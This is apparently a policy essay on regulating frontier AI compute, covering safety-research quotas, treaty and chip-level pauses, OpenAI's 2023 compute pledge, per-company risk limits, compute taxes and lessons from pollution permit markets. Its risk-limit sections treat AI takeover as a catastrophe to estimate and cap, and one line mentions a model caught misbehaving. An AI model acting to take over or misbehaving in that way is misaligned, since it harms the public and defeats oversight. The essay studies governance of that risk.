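Publication removes most of the reason to disguise capabilities research, but it gives a company no reason to do good safety research. A company could repeat an old experiment on a very large scale, publish the results and meet its minimum without learning anything. To know whether the rules were "producing safety progress", the government would still need someone to judge the research, though that person could assess it as a whole instead of ruling on each project. Publishing an advance in capabilities also spreads it, including to China, which is one reason the authors would limit the publication requirement to safety research when the United States acts alone.

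### Limits in treaties, training runs and chips

American limits would not bind Chinese companies. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, so limits at home could provide at most about a year of delay. Longer delays would need an international agreement.

One draft treaty, written in 2023, would ban any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Although its title refers to a global compute cap, it limits the compute used to train each system, not the world's total, so a country could train as many smaller models as it liked. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and 10,000 modern chips would reach it in about three days. Because the ban covers possession and use as well as training, it would outlaw many of the models in use today. Governments would review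 the limit every year, since better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous. Any state could leave on six months' notice.

A proposal on an internet forum would tie testing to the size of each training run. Above one threshold, independent inspectors would have to oversee the run, test the model for dangerous abilities at several points and stop the training if necessary. Above a higher threshold, the run would be illegal unless an expert board and the participating governments approved it. The inspectors would get a fixed fraction of the run's compute, so a developer could not meet the requirement by paying for tests of another developer's model.

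The proposal does not specify the fraction. At 2%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would provide 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for testing. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with a trillion parameters could produce about a trillion tokens for the inspectors, far more than they could read. A fixed fraction would guarantee enough compute for testing, but inspectors might still lack time or good tests.

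The same proposal would include in a run's total the compute used for any earlier model it builds on and for any model that produced some of its training data. A developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting a large run into three smaller ones, since the last run's total would include the compute from the other two. But inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of every model, including parts that other companies trained.

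The most recent proposal would build the limit into the hardware. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a "hardwired" pause of about ten years, which two of them explained in an interview with Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Some of these could have a particular model built permanently into their circuits, and others could run only models that had passed safety standards. Developers would have no training allowance to sell, because their new chips would be impractical for training.

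Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, argue that a few governments could enforce this because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Cheating with existing chips would also be hard to hide. Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

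A pause that limits only training becomes weaker over time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing during such a pause, so a secret programme would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. Making new chips inference-only would reduce this danger, because they would add little to a country's ability to train. It would not remove the danger, since some training methods rely on a model generating many practice answers, which these chips might be able to do.

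The plan also depends on finding most of the existing training chips. The English version of the article, in Mint, warns that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of these chips. It adds that a pause could turn today's frontier developers into privileged monopolists, and that the American and Chinese governments might lack the patience to sustain it. The article assumes that both governments want a pause, provided each can verify that the other is complying. The tools for this verification are still being developed.

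### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The closest thing to a real test of a numerical safety share began in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

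The pledge was smaller than many people thought, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would later acquire. It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread that amount over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

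These readings lead to very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough chips by July 2023 to provide 100 units of compute a year, and its total then doubled annually. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. If the pledge meant 20 units a year, safety research would get 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. If the pledge meant 5 units a year, safety research would get 20 units, or 1.3%.

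All six of Kahn's sources said the team did not get close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter and gave the team much less than it had promised, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between reviews. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the announcement. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. A *New Yorker* investigation found that the team had received only about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary in April 2026.

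OpenAI could say that it has not yet broken the pledge. The four years run until July 2027, OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, and a slow start is compatible with the last of the three readings. The company moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, describes this as an alternative to keeping them isolated. The move might help safety researchers influence the company's main models, but it also makes the pledge harder to check, because there is no longer a separate team whose compute an outsider could count. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the 20% it has delivered.

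In August 2026, OpenAI announced that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This does not fulfil the earlier 20% promise. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the figure is the extra compute needed to monitor running models, as a proportion of the inference being monitored. If OpenAI monitored half its compute, the extra cost would be 10% of its original total. The money would pay for supervising current models, whereas the 2023 team was meant to find ways of controlling much more capable ones. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin examining its models and safeguards from inside the company.

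The pledge's failure shows that a percentage means little unless people have agreed what it is a percentage of, over what period, and who can check it. It does not show that companies would ignore a legal minimum, because the pledge was voluntary. The AI Futures proposal handles checking better than OpenAI did, but a law based on it would still have to specify whether "compute" means the chips a company owns or the hours it uses them, and whether old chips count the same as new ones.

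### The cost of treating every developer alike

Economists would object that equal shares waste money, just as equal pollution cuts do when one factory can cut more cheaply than another. The amount wasted depends on how much the companies' costs differ.

Suppose a company that spends a share *s* of its compute on safety has a cost of cs²/2, where a higher *c* means that safety work is more expensive for it. If two companies of equal size must average 25%, they would trade until c₁s₁ = c₂s₂, when one more percentage point would cost them both the same. The table shows the results for the same risks as in the earlier example.

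| Second company's costs, compared with the first's | Shares after trading | Saving from trading | Combined risk with equal shares | Combined risk after trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 25% and 25% | None | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Twice as high | 33% and 17% | 11% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Five times as high | 42% and 8% | 44% | 4.9% | 7.2% |

Trading saves money by letting the second company do less safety work, which also raises the risk. The government could use the saving to require more work in total. In the last row, it could raise the average requirement from 25% to about 34% at the same cost as equal shares. But the second company would still spend only 11%, and the combined risk would be 5.8%, higher than under equal shares. With other numbers, trading could be better than equal shares, particularly if the work helped both companies. If they shared all its benefits, trading would save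 44% in the last row without adding risk.

The AI Futures proposal already makes some allowance for this by letting a company donate compute to nonprofit researchers to meet its safety share, so one with a weak safety team would not have to waste a quarter of its chips on poor research. But a company could also give away its entire safety share and do no safety work on its own models. The proposal would still slow that company down, because it would have only 5% of its compute left for making its models more capable. A government that wanted every model tested would need a separate requirement that companies could not meet through donations.

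Companies also differ in ways unrelated to the cost of safety research. A company with hundreds of millions of users could meet the 70% customer share fairly easily, but one still developing its first product could not. Under equal shares, a developer with good safeguards would also face the same requirements as one with poor safeguards. Lifland and colleagues accept that such limits are cruder than an assessment of each company's risk, but argue that they would "apply to all frontier companies equally", so a government could not use them to punish a company it disliked. A government might still take a bribe to overlook a violation, but they think this would be easier to expose than a biased judgement about risk.

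## The case for regulating risk or price instead of quantities

Compute permits and minimum shares both regulate a number instead of the danger it is meant to track. Some critics think any such number will soon stop tracking the danger, so they would regulate the company or its estimated risk instead. Economists also suggest setting a price on compute and letting developers decide how much to use.

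### How a legal number loses its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes how laws fail when they rely on a poor stand-in for their purpose. One of its cases closely resembles a compute cap. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers to keep them away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined supercomputers by speed, and in 1991 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second.

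Ordinary computers soon exceeded the limit, as the article recounts, and foreign companies were making them too. American manufacturers lost sales because of the limit, while it kept fewer and fewer machines from the buyers it was meant to stop. The government raised it six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then engineers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A buyer who could not import one machine rated at 100,000 could import a hundred rated at 1,000 each and connect them. The government kept limits of this kind until 2006, although for nearly seven years they had had little to do with what it wanted to prevent.

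A fixed compute threshold for AI would become both too broad and too narrow. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it, including many who pose no special danger. As methods improve, developers below it can match models that once needed far more compute. The cost of training a simple model to 93% accuracy on a standard image test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

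The article on misspecification recommends stating a threshold's purpose in the law, reviewing it often and letting agencies change it quickly. The US Commerce Department has made such a change once. After it restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified chips that complied with the rules. A year later the department restricted those chips too, with less than a week's notice. Corrections would be harder under a permit scheme, because developers would have paid for permits in the old unit, and those whose permits lost value would have a reason to fight the change.

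### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Its sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and the paper says lawmakers could count spending on compute alone.

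Their main evidence against compute thresholds is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. Many people had expected the release to use far more training compute than GPT-4. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the bill that California's governor vetoed later that month.

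Regulators would also struggle to agree on what training compute includes. They would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate training data, or to count a failed stretch of training that the developer repeats. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, they would also have to decide whether all its use counts as training. Under a permit scheme, each decision would affect how much developers pay for permits.

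Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American regulators largely supervise as whole companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

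Spending is still a proxy, and a company could try to split it among subsidiaries. The paper argues that the law already has ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. If dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, the paper would still regulate the leading companies, but it admits to having no very good answer for the rest.

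Their proposal specifies whom the law would cover but not what it would require, which could range from disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants. It could therefore support a quota or replace one. If a cap covered all of a company's compute, the company would gain nothing by passing off a large training run as three small ones. But a regulator would still have to count the compute, so the authors' objections would still apply.

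### A maximum permitted risk

Lifland and colleagues, who proposed the minimum shares, think a limit on risk itself would be the best system if the government could run it well. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that each frontier company's work over a coming period causes an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a maximum.

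Their example is a maximum risk of 1% a month for each company. They imagine that assessors expect AI development, at full speed, to take 18 months to get from AI that can do all programming to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. The assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% without the rule and about 40% with it, if the United States is to stay ahead of China. If three companies work for 18 months, and each runs a 1% risk every month, the chance of avoiding a takeover throughout is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58%, which leaves a total risk of about 42%.

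This result depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the rule slowed companies enough to stretch the period to 30 months, a risk of 1% a month would add up to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the monthly limit to just under 0.6%. A monthly limit therefore controls total risk only if the government can predict how long the period will last or adjust the limit along the way.

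The paper calls a risk limit of 1% a month "enormously high". US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is nearly 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. Even so, the paper says companies might find the limit extremely difficult to meet, because AI would be changing so quickly.

A limit on risk would reward precautions that a limit on compute would not. A company could stay under it by withdrawing a model that it had caught misbehaving, or by using a less efficient kind of model whose reasoning people can follow. The company could also move faster when it had good evidence of safety. Risk would also be a better unit for trading than compute, though the authors don't propose this. If three companies each create a 1% risk of catastrophe in a given month, the total risk is about 3%,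 and it would be about the same if one company bought the others' allowances and created all the risk itself.

But trading would need accurate estimates, and assessors have little practice at making them. The authors point out that METR, which tests frontier models, gave no probabilities in a report on AI companies' risks. Companies would press assessors to judge their models safe. Estimates that cover only the next few months would also give companies little reason to do safety research that takes years to produce results, and might overlook the danger of a rival stealing a model. The authors worry that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company has a reason not to look for dangers if finding them triggers regulation. Assessors inside the company could reduce this problem by looking for the dangers themselves.

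### Acting only when research becomes dangerous

A quota imposes costs from the first day, whether or not the danger is real. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes waiting for a sign of danger before slowing anything down. The government would work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, making AI safer, or making society better able to withstand attacks.

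This might appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, since those who expect no acceleration would expect no slowdown either. The report, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but also notes that the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, says its authors aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

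The government would have to notice a crossing and respond quickly. The report says that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. If automated research shortened that to one month, a government that took six months to act would face models able to complete tasks 64 times as long. Companies hold much of the information the government needs, so the report recommends laws requiring more disclosure. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, which would write guidelines for managing the risks. A quota already in force would avoid the delay, though the government might have set it at the wrong level.

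### Taxing compute

The government could also discourage large training runs with a tax. Under a permit scheme, it fixes the amount of compute and the market sets the price, whereas under a tax it fixes the price and developers choose the amount. At $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the tax on a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be $200 million, and any number of developers could pay it and go ahead.

Sammet and Wale designed a tax of this kind for an AI governance hackathon. They would multiply a model's number of parameters by the amount of its training data, then charge a rate that depends on the type of data. For a language model, training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this is close to a compute tax. The tax on a small model that identifies skin cancer from photographs would be very low.

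They illustrate the rate with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They assume that OpenAI trained it on 45 terabytes of text, and choose a rate at which OpenAI would owe $1 billion, about 200 times what the training cost. But OpenAI reports in its GPT-3 paper that it filtered those 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes before training. At the same rate, the tax on the filtered text would be less than $13 million. A tax therefore has to be defined as carefully as a cap.

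Sammet and Wale prefer a tax that rises in proportion to a model's size over one that rises steeply near the size they consider dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would owe $1 trillion, and someone finds a way to build it with half the parameters. The proportional tax would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, while a very steep tax might fall to almost nothing.

A reader who commented on the proposal doubts the comparison with carbon taxes because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, while harm from AI might come suddenly, from the first developer to train a sufficiently capable model. *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, shows why this difference matters.

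### Weitzman's comparison

If the government knew exactly what it would cost developers to give up compute, a tax and a cap could achieve the same result. When it misjudges the cost, a tax leaves the amount of compute too high or too low, while a cap holds the amount steady and makes developers bear the unexpected cost. Weitzman compared the average losses. The expected gain from using a tax instead of a cap is

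Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″².

Here C″ measures how quickly the cost of giving up another unit of compute rises as developers give up more. B″ measures how the damage prevented by giving up another unit changes as they give up more, and it is normally negative because the first cuts prevent the most damage. σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of giving up another unit. Since σ² and C″² are positive, a tax does better than a cap when B″ + C″ is positive and worse when it is negative.

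Suppose the government expects that giving up a tenth unit would cost developers $100 million and prevent $100 million of damage, so it aims for ten units. Each unit costs $10 million more to give up than the one before, so C″ = 10. The government's estimate of each unit's cost is equally likely to be $50 million too high or $50 million too low, so σ² = 50² = 2,500. Under a cap, developers give up ten units in either case. Under a tax of $100 million a unit, they give up five if costs are higher than expected and 15 if costs are lower.

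If each further unit of compute given up prevents $2 million less damage than the one before, B″ = −2 and Δ = 100, so the tax is better by $100 million on average. When costs are high, developers under the tax give up five units instead of ten, which saves them $625 million and causes $525 million of extra damage. If each further unit prevents $40 million less damage, B″ = −40 and Δ = −375, so the cap is better by $375 million on average. Developers still save $625 million when costs are high, but the extra damage is $1 billion. A cap is better when damage rises steeply because it rules out using too much compute, which would be very harmful.

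If AI becomes dangerous suddenly at a certain level of compute, the case for a cap depends on knowing where that level is. Suppose a catastrophe will occur if compute passes some level between 0 and 100 units, and the government considers every level in that range equally likely. Each unit then adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, so B″ is zero and a tax is better under the formula. Uncertainty about how compute relates to danger therefore weakens the case for a cap over a tax, as well as the case for counting compute at all.

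The formula also requires the government to put a price on the damage, which many people would refuse to do for human extinction, and it leaves out irreversibility. A government can raise a carbon tax that turns out too low, but it might not be able to correct a compute tax before the harm is irreversible. Governments could also combine price and quantity regulation by putting a price ceiling or floor on tradeable permits.

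### When dearer compute makes AI safer

A tax and a cap with tradeable permits both make compute more expensive for developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what this does to safety. Developers compete for a prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. A developer's performance *p* and safety *s* are

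p = BX_p^β

s = AX_s^α p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute the developer uses for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety improve with more compute, while θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is expressed as odds, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance that the developer does not cause a disaster.

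When developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of compute increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose the higher price makes a developer halve both kinds of spending. This multiplies *s*, the odds of avoiding disaster, by 2^(θβ−α). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, odds of 9 to 1 rise to 10.7 to 1, and the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 8.5%. With θ = 0.5, the odds fall to 7.6 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises to 11.7%. In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their compute, but the same condition holds.

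More expensive compute therefore helps if the difficulty of making models safe grows faster than extra safety spending can offset. Nobody knows whether that is true of frontier AI. The paper cites a 2022 study, in which models trained to be harmless improved with size about as much as models trained to be helpful, as a sign that cheaper compute might improve safety. But the study is weak evidence about much more capable models.

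The results are less predictable when only one developer gets cheaper compute. A large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can take more care. A smaller discount can make disaster more likely, because rivals may cut safety to keep up. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the more productive developer is often better. Helping the more cautious developer isn't reliably better, unless its rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster.

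These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers rather than from proofs. Developers in the model also choose only once and buy only compute.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary on Jensen's website, concludes that simply changing compute prices is not "an especially promising way to improve safety" and suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are "probably much better". Raising the price of all compute also makes safety work more expensive, while an audit discount rewards that work directly. The paper leaves such discounts to future research, so the model has not shown how well they would work. Christoph's risk weights are a discount of this kind, because a developer with better safeguards needs fewer permits for the same run. The model therefore supports the weights in his scheme more than the cap.

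### Why quota supporters prefer counts

If passing an audit saved a developer $100 million, the developer would train and present its models with the audit in mind. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) observes that developers already organise their work around standard tests and safety audits. It argues that replacing each worn-out test with a better one leaves regulators chasing a problem they helped to create. Developers would have the same incentive to game estimates of risk if regulation relied on them.

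Supporters of quotas reply that judgements about risk are easier to manipulate than counts. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. With equal weights, the average is 1.5% and the company fails a 1% limit. If the government cuts the third assessor's weight to 10% and gives the others 45% each, the average falls to just under 1% and the company passes. Using the same weights for every company would make it harder to favour one of them, but the government could still be lenient with all of them.

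Lifland and colleagues accept this weakness in the system they prefer. If a company has to use 70,000 of its chips to serve customers and uses only 60,000, auditors can find the shortfall in its records, but they could not prove from any record that a risk estimate was biased.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* defends some simple rules on similar grounds. Drivers and police can follow "Speed Limit 55" more easily than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely above the limit and others dangerously below it. A speed limit keeps working because the danger of driving at 55 miles an hour changes slowly, but the supercomputer limit, which was also a clear number, failed because computers changed quickly.

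Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with simple limits and move towards a risk limit as the government gets better at running one. In the meantime, assessors could publish estimates with no legal effect, which would show how much the assessors disagree before any company's plans depended on their estimates.

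## Whether trading would concentrate compute where the danger is greatest

Trading compute permits is harmless only if a unit of compute does the same damage whoever uses it. That is probably not the case, because one large training run may be far more dangerous than several small ones. But trading could also leave fewer, larger developers, who might compete less and take more care.

### Equal damage and trading ratios

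When one firm sells a unit to another, total damage changes by the damage the unit does in the buyer's hands minus the damage it would have done in the seller's. That difference is zero for carbon dioxide but not for soot. Permits go to the firms that will pay most for them, so trading adds to the harm if those firms also tend to do the most damage per unit. If willingness to pay and damage per unit are unrelated, the good and bad trades roughly cancel out.

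An early idea for handling unequal damage was a separate market for each pair of polluter and victim. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, a 1972 paper by the economist W. David Montgomery, pointed out that each such market would have only one buyer and one seller. The paper analysed licences tied to the places where pollution lands, so a power station whose smoke reached three towns would need a licence for each town. This protects every town, but each firm has to trade in several markets at once, and regulators have generally found it too complicated.

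Trading ratios are simpler. Suppose a tonne of pollution does $4,000 of harm from a power station near a city and $1,000 from one in the countryside. If the city station buys one permit from the rural station, it emits one more tonne, the rural station emits one less, and total harm rises by $3,000. If it has to buy four permits for each extra tonne, the rural station cuts four tonnes and total harm stays the same. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, estimated that such ratios would save between $310 million and $940 million a year in the US market for sulphur dioxide. They explained in an article for the Cato Institute that regulators had lacked figures for the damage from each source, but that better computer models could now supply them.

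Even with such figures, a ratio based on estimated damage can reward a power station for polluting more. Fraas and Lutter (2012), in a comment on *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, noted that the estimated damage from nitrogen oxides is negative in many urban counties because of how the gases react with the air there.

An AI regulator would have much less evidence than a pollution regulator. Pollution researchers can trace smoke to a town and look up how many people die there, but nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by training runs. Christoph's risk weights are trading ratios based on a developer's safeguards, and they don't depend on the size of its runs.

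### Ten developers and one buyer

Suppose ten developers each hold permits for 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and one buys all the others' permits. Total permitted compute is still 10²⁷ FLOP a year, but the largest possible run is ten times bigger. If risk grows with the square of a run's size, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP carries one unit of risk, then ten such runs carry 10 units in total, while one run of 10²⁷ FLOP carries 100.

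The purchase alone does not add risk, because if the buyer trained ten models of the original size, the risk would still be 10 units. Whether the buyer would prefer one large model depends on how a run's commercial value grows with its size. If value grows with the square root of size, a run of ten units is worth only 3.2 times as much as a run of one unit, so nobody would combine permits to train one. If value grows with size to the power of 1.5, the large run is worth 31.6 times as much, and its developer could pay all the others more than their permits are worth to them. Permits would therefore tend to concentrate when being far ahead is especially profitable, which may also be when large runs are most dangerous.

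A trading ratio could correct for size by requiring *x*² permits for a run of *x* units. Ten permits would then cover either ten runs of one unit or one run of about 3.2 units, and the total risk would be the same if risk grew with the square of size. If risk grew with the cube instead, the single run would carry about 32 units of risk, compared with 10 for the ten smaller runs. The rule would also increase the reward for disguising large runs, since a developer who passed off a 3.2-unit run as ten equal smaller ones would need only one permit instead of ten.

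### Fewer rivals and more care

A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose its lead if a rival is one month behind, but with no close rival it only delays some revenue. A market that left one developer with all the permits might therefore make that developer more careful. Governments would also have fewer companies to inspect, and spies would have fewer to steal from.

How much more careful it would have to be depends on how steeply risk rises with the size of a run. The table compares ten runs of one unit with one run of ten units.

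| Risk grows in proportion to | Total risk of ten small runs | Risk of one large run | Cut in risk needed to make concentration harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of size | 10 | 3.2 | None |
| Size | 10 | 10 | None |
| Size to the power of 1.5 | 10 | 32 | 68% |
| Square of size | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Cube of size | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

Partial concentration may be worse than either extreme. If two developers each hold half the permits, their largest runs each carry 25 units of risk under the square rule, or 50 together, and the developers are still racing. This fits Jensen and colleagues' finding that a moderate advantage for one developer can raise the risk of disaster, while a very large one lowers it. Concentration within the United States would also leave Chinese competitors in the race unless the cap applied to them too.

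To help decide this question, researchers could measure how quickly dangerous abilities and safeguard failures increase with size in models trained by the same method. If both rose slowly over a wide range of sizes, the worry about large runs would be weaker. Researchers would still have to make an assumption about how test results relate to the chance of a catastrophe.

They could also examine whether a company tests a model for less time when a rival has just released a better one, and whether it spends more of its compute on safety after a rival drops out. The comparison would have to account for how dangerous each model is, since companies may test a more dangerous model for longer whatever their rivals are doing. Most of the necessary records are inside the companies, so outside assessors working there would be well placed to collect them.

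### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

Pollution markets offer better evidence on whether permits end up where emissions do the most harm. The best known began in 1995, when the US government capped sulphur dioxide from power stations to reduce acid rain. It started with the 110 dirtiest coal-fired plants and from 2000 covered every generating unit above 25 megawatts. Each unit received free permits based on the fuel it had burned in 1985–87. Its owner could save them for later years or sell them anywhere in the country, and each permit allowed one ton of emissions wherever it was used.

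Emissions from power stations fell from about 17 million tons in 1980 to 10.2 million in 2002. They were still above the long-run cap of 8.95 million because companies were using permits they had saved in the 1990s. The Environmental Defense Fund reports that the first group of plants cut their emissions far below the legal limit in that decade. The cap limited total emissions, while trading affected what the cuts cost and where the remaining pollution came from.

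Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, estimated both effects for 2002. To measure the saving, they modelled how the operators of 761 coal-fired units chose between types of coal and scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. They then predicted what the operators would have done if all 761 had faced the same emissions limit per unit of fuel, with total emissions unchanged. Trading saved about $200 million, about a fifth of the units' compliance costs.

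Earlier forecasts put the yearly saving at between $784 million and $1.92 billion once the programme was fully running. Chan and colleagues call their own figure a lower bound, partly because the cap was still fairly loose in 2002. Some companies also passed up savings by installing scrubbers on fourteen of the units. These scrubbers cost between $247 and $1,702 per ton removed, when a one-ton permit cost about $160.

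To measure the effect on health, the researchers compared actual pollution with what would have happened if every unit in the programme had emitted only what its own permits allowed, including any it had saved. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases. With trading, the damage was $2.1 billion (1.8%) higher, and about 390 more people died early. Power stations in the sparsely populated West had sold permits to others in the Midwest and East, where many more people breathed the pollution.

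The pattern arose because most low-sulphur coal comes from western mines. Eastern power stations had to pay to transport it and often found permits cheaper, but their pollution did more harm. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the $2.1 billion with the $200 million saving, because the two figures cover different sets of plants. When they compared the 761 units with the uniform limit instead, trading slightly reduced the damage, by $170 million. The $2.1 billion estimate also depends on how they value deaths and how deadly they assume the pollution is. Under their alternative assumptions, the increase in damage ranges from $750 million to $3.4 billion.

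A later market for nitrogen oxides, which covered power stations in 20 eastern states during the summers of 2003 to 2008, did not have this problem. In *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, Deschenes and Weber (2025) estimated how each generating unit responded and what its cuts cost. They put the total cost at $413 million, and calculated that equal percentage cuts at every coal-fired unit would have cost about six times as much. The air quality benefits were similar in both cases, because the plants where cuts were expensive were not consistently the ones whose pollution did the most harm. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

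The two markets suggest that a regulator should look at who is likely to buy before allowing trade. In the sulphur dioxide market, high bidders did more harm largely because most people lived in a different part of the country from the coal. The connection between high bids and harm could be more direct for compute, if the highest bidder is the developer closest to a breakthrough.

### Los Angeles and the price spike

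In 1994 the air pollution authority for Los Angeles replaced more than 40 rules with a permit market called RECLAIM, which mainly covered nitrogen oxides. It applied to 392 facilities, including refineries, factories and power stations. Pollution was worse near the coast, so coastal facilities could buy permits only from one another, while inland facilities could buy from either zone. This rule worked as a crude trading ratio because it stopped inland permits from moving to the coast.

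*What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) compares these facilities with others in California that stayed under ordinary rules. It matches each RECLAIM facility with three others in the same industry that had released similar amounts before 1994, all in areas that failed federal smog standards. By 2004–05, emissions at the average RECLAIM facility had fallen by about 21 tons a year more than at its matches, or 20% of what it had released before the scheme. The paper finds no sign that production moved to facilities outside the market. Because it compares the whole scheme with ordinary rules, it cannot separate the effect of trading from that of the cap.

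Some local groups feared that trading would move pollution into poor and minority neighbourhoods. Fowlie and colleagues looked at who lived within half a mile, one mile and two miles of each facility, and found no significant link between the scheme's effect on emissions and residents' income or race. The few areas that ended up with more pollution than they would have under ordinary rules were slightly richer and whiter than average.

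Grainger and Ruangmas (2017), in *Who Wins from Emissions Trading?*, repeated the comparison with a model of how air carries pollution, since it does not spread evenly in a circle. They found that richer areas gained more from the scheme. Among areas with similar incomes, Black residents did better than white residents and Hispanic residents did worse. Mansur and Sheriff, in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low Income and Minority Communities?*, concluded that every group gained and that the overall distribution became more equal. Researchers still disagree about who gained most from RECLAIM, even though they had detailed records of what each facility released.

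RECLAIM's worst failure was a spike in permit prices. Until 1999 the authority had issued more permits than facilities needed, so a permit for a ton of nitrogen oxides cost only about $2,000 in January 2000. That year California ran short of electricity and the region's power stations generated much more than usual. By March 2001 the price had passed $120,000. Two months later the authority removed 14 power producers from the market, charged them $15,000 for each ton above their allocation and ordered them to install better pollution controls. By 2002 the price was back below $2,000.

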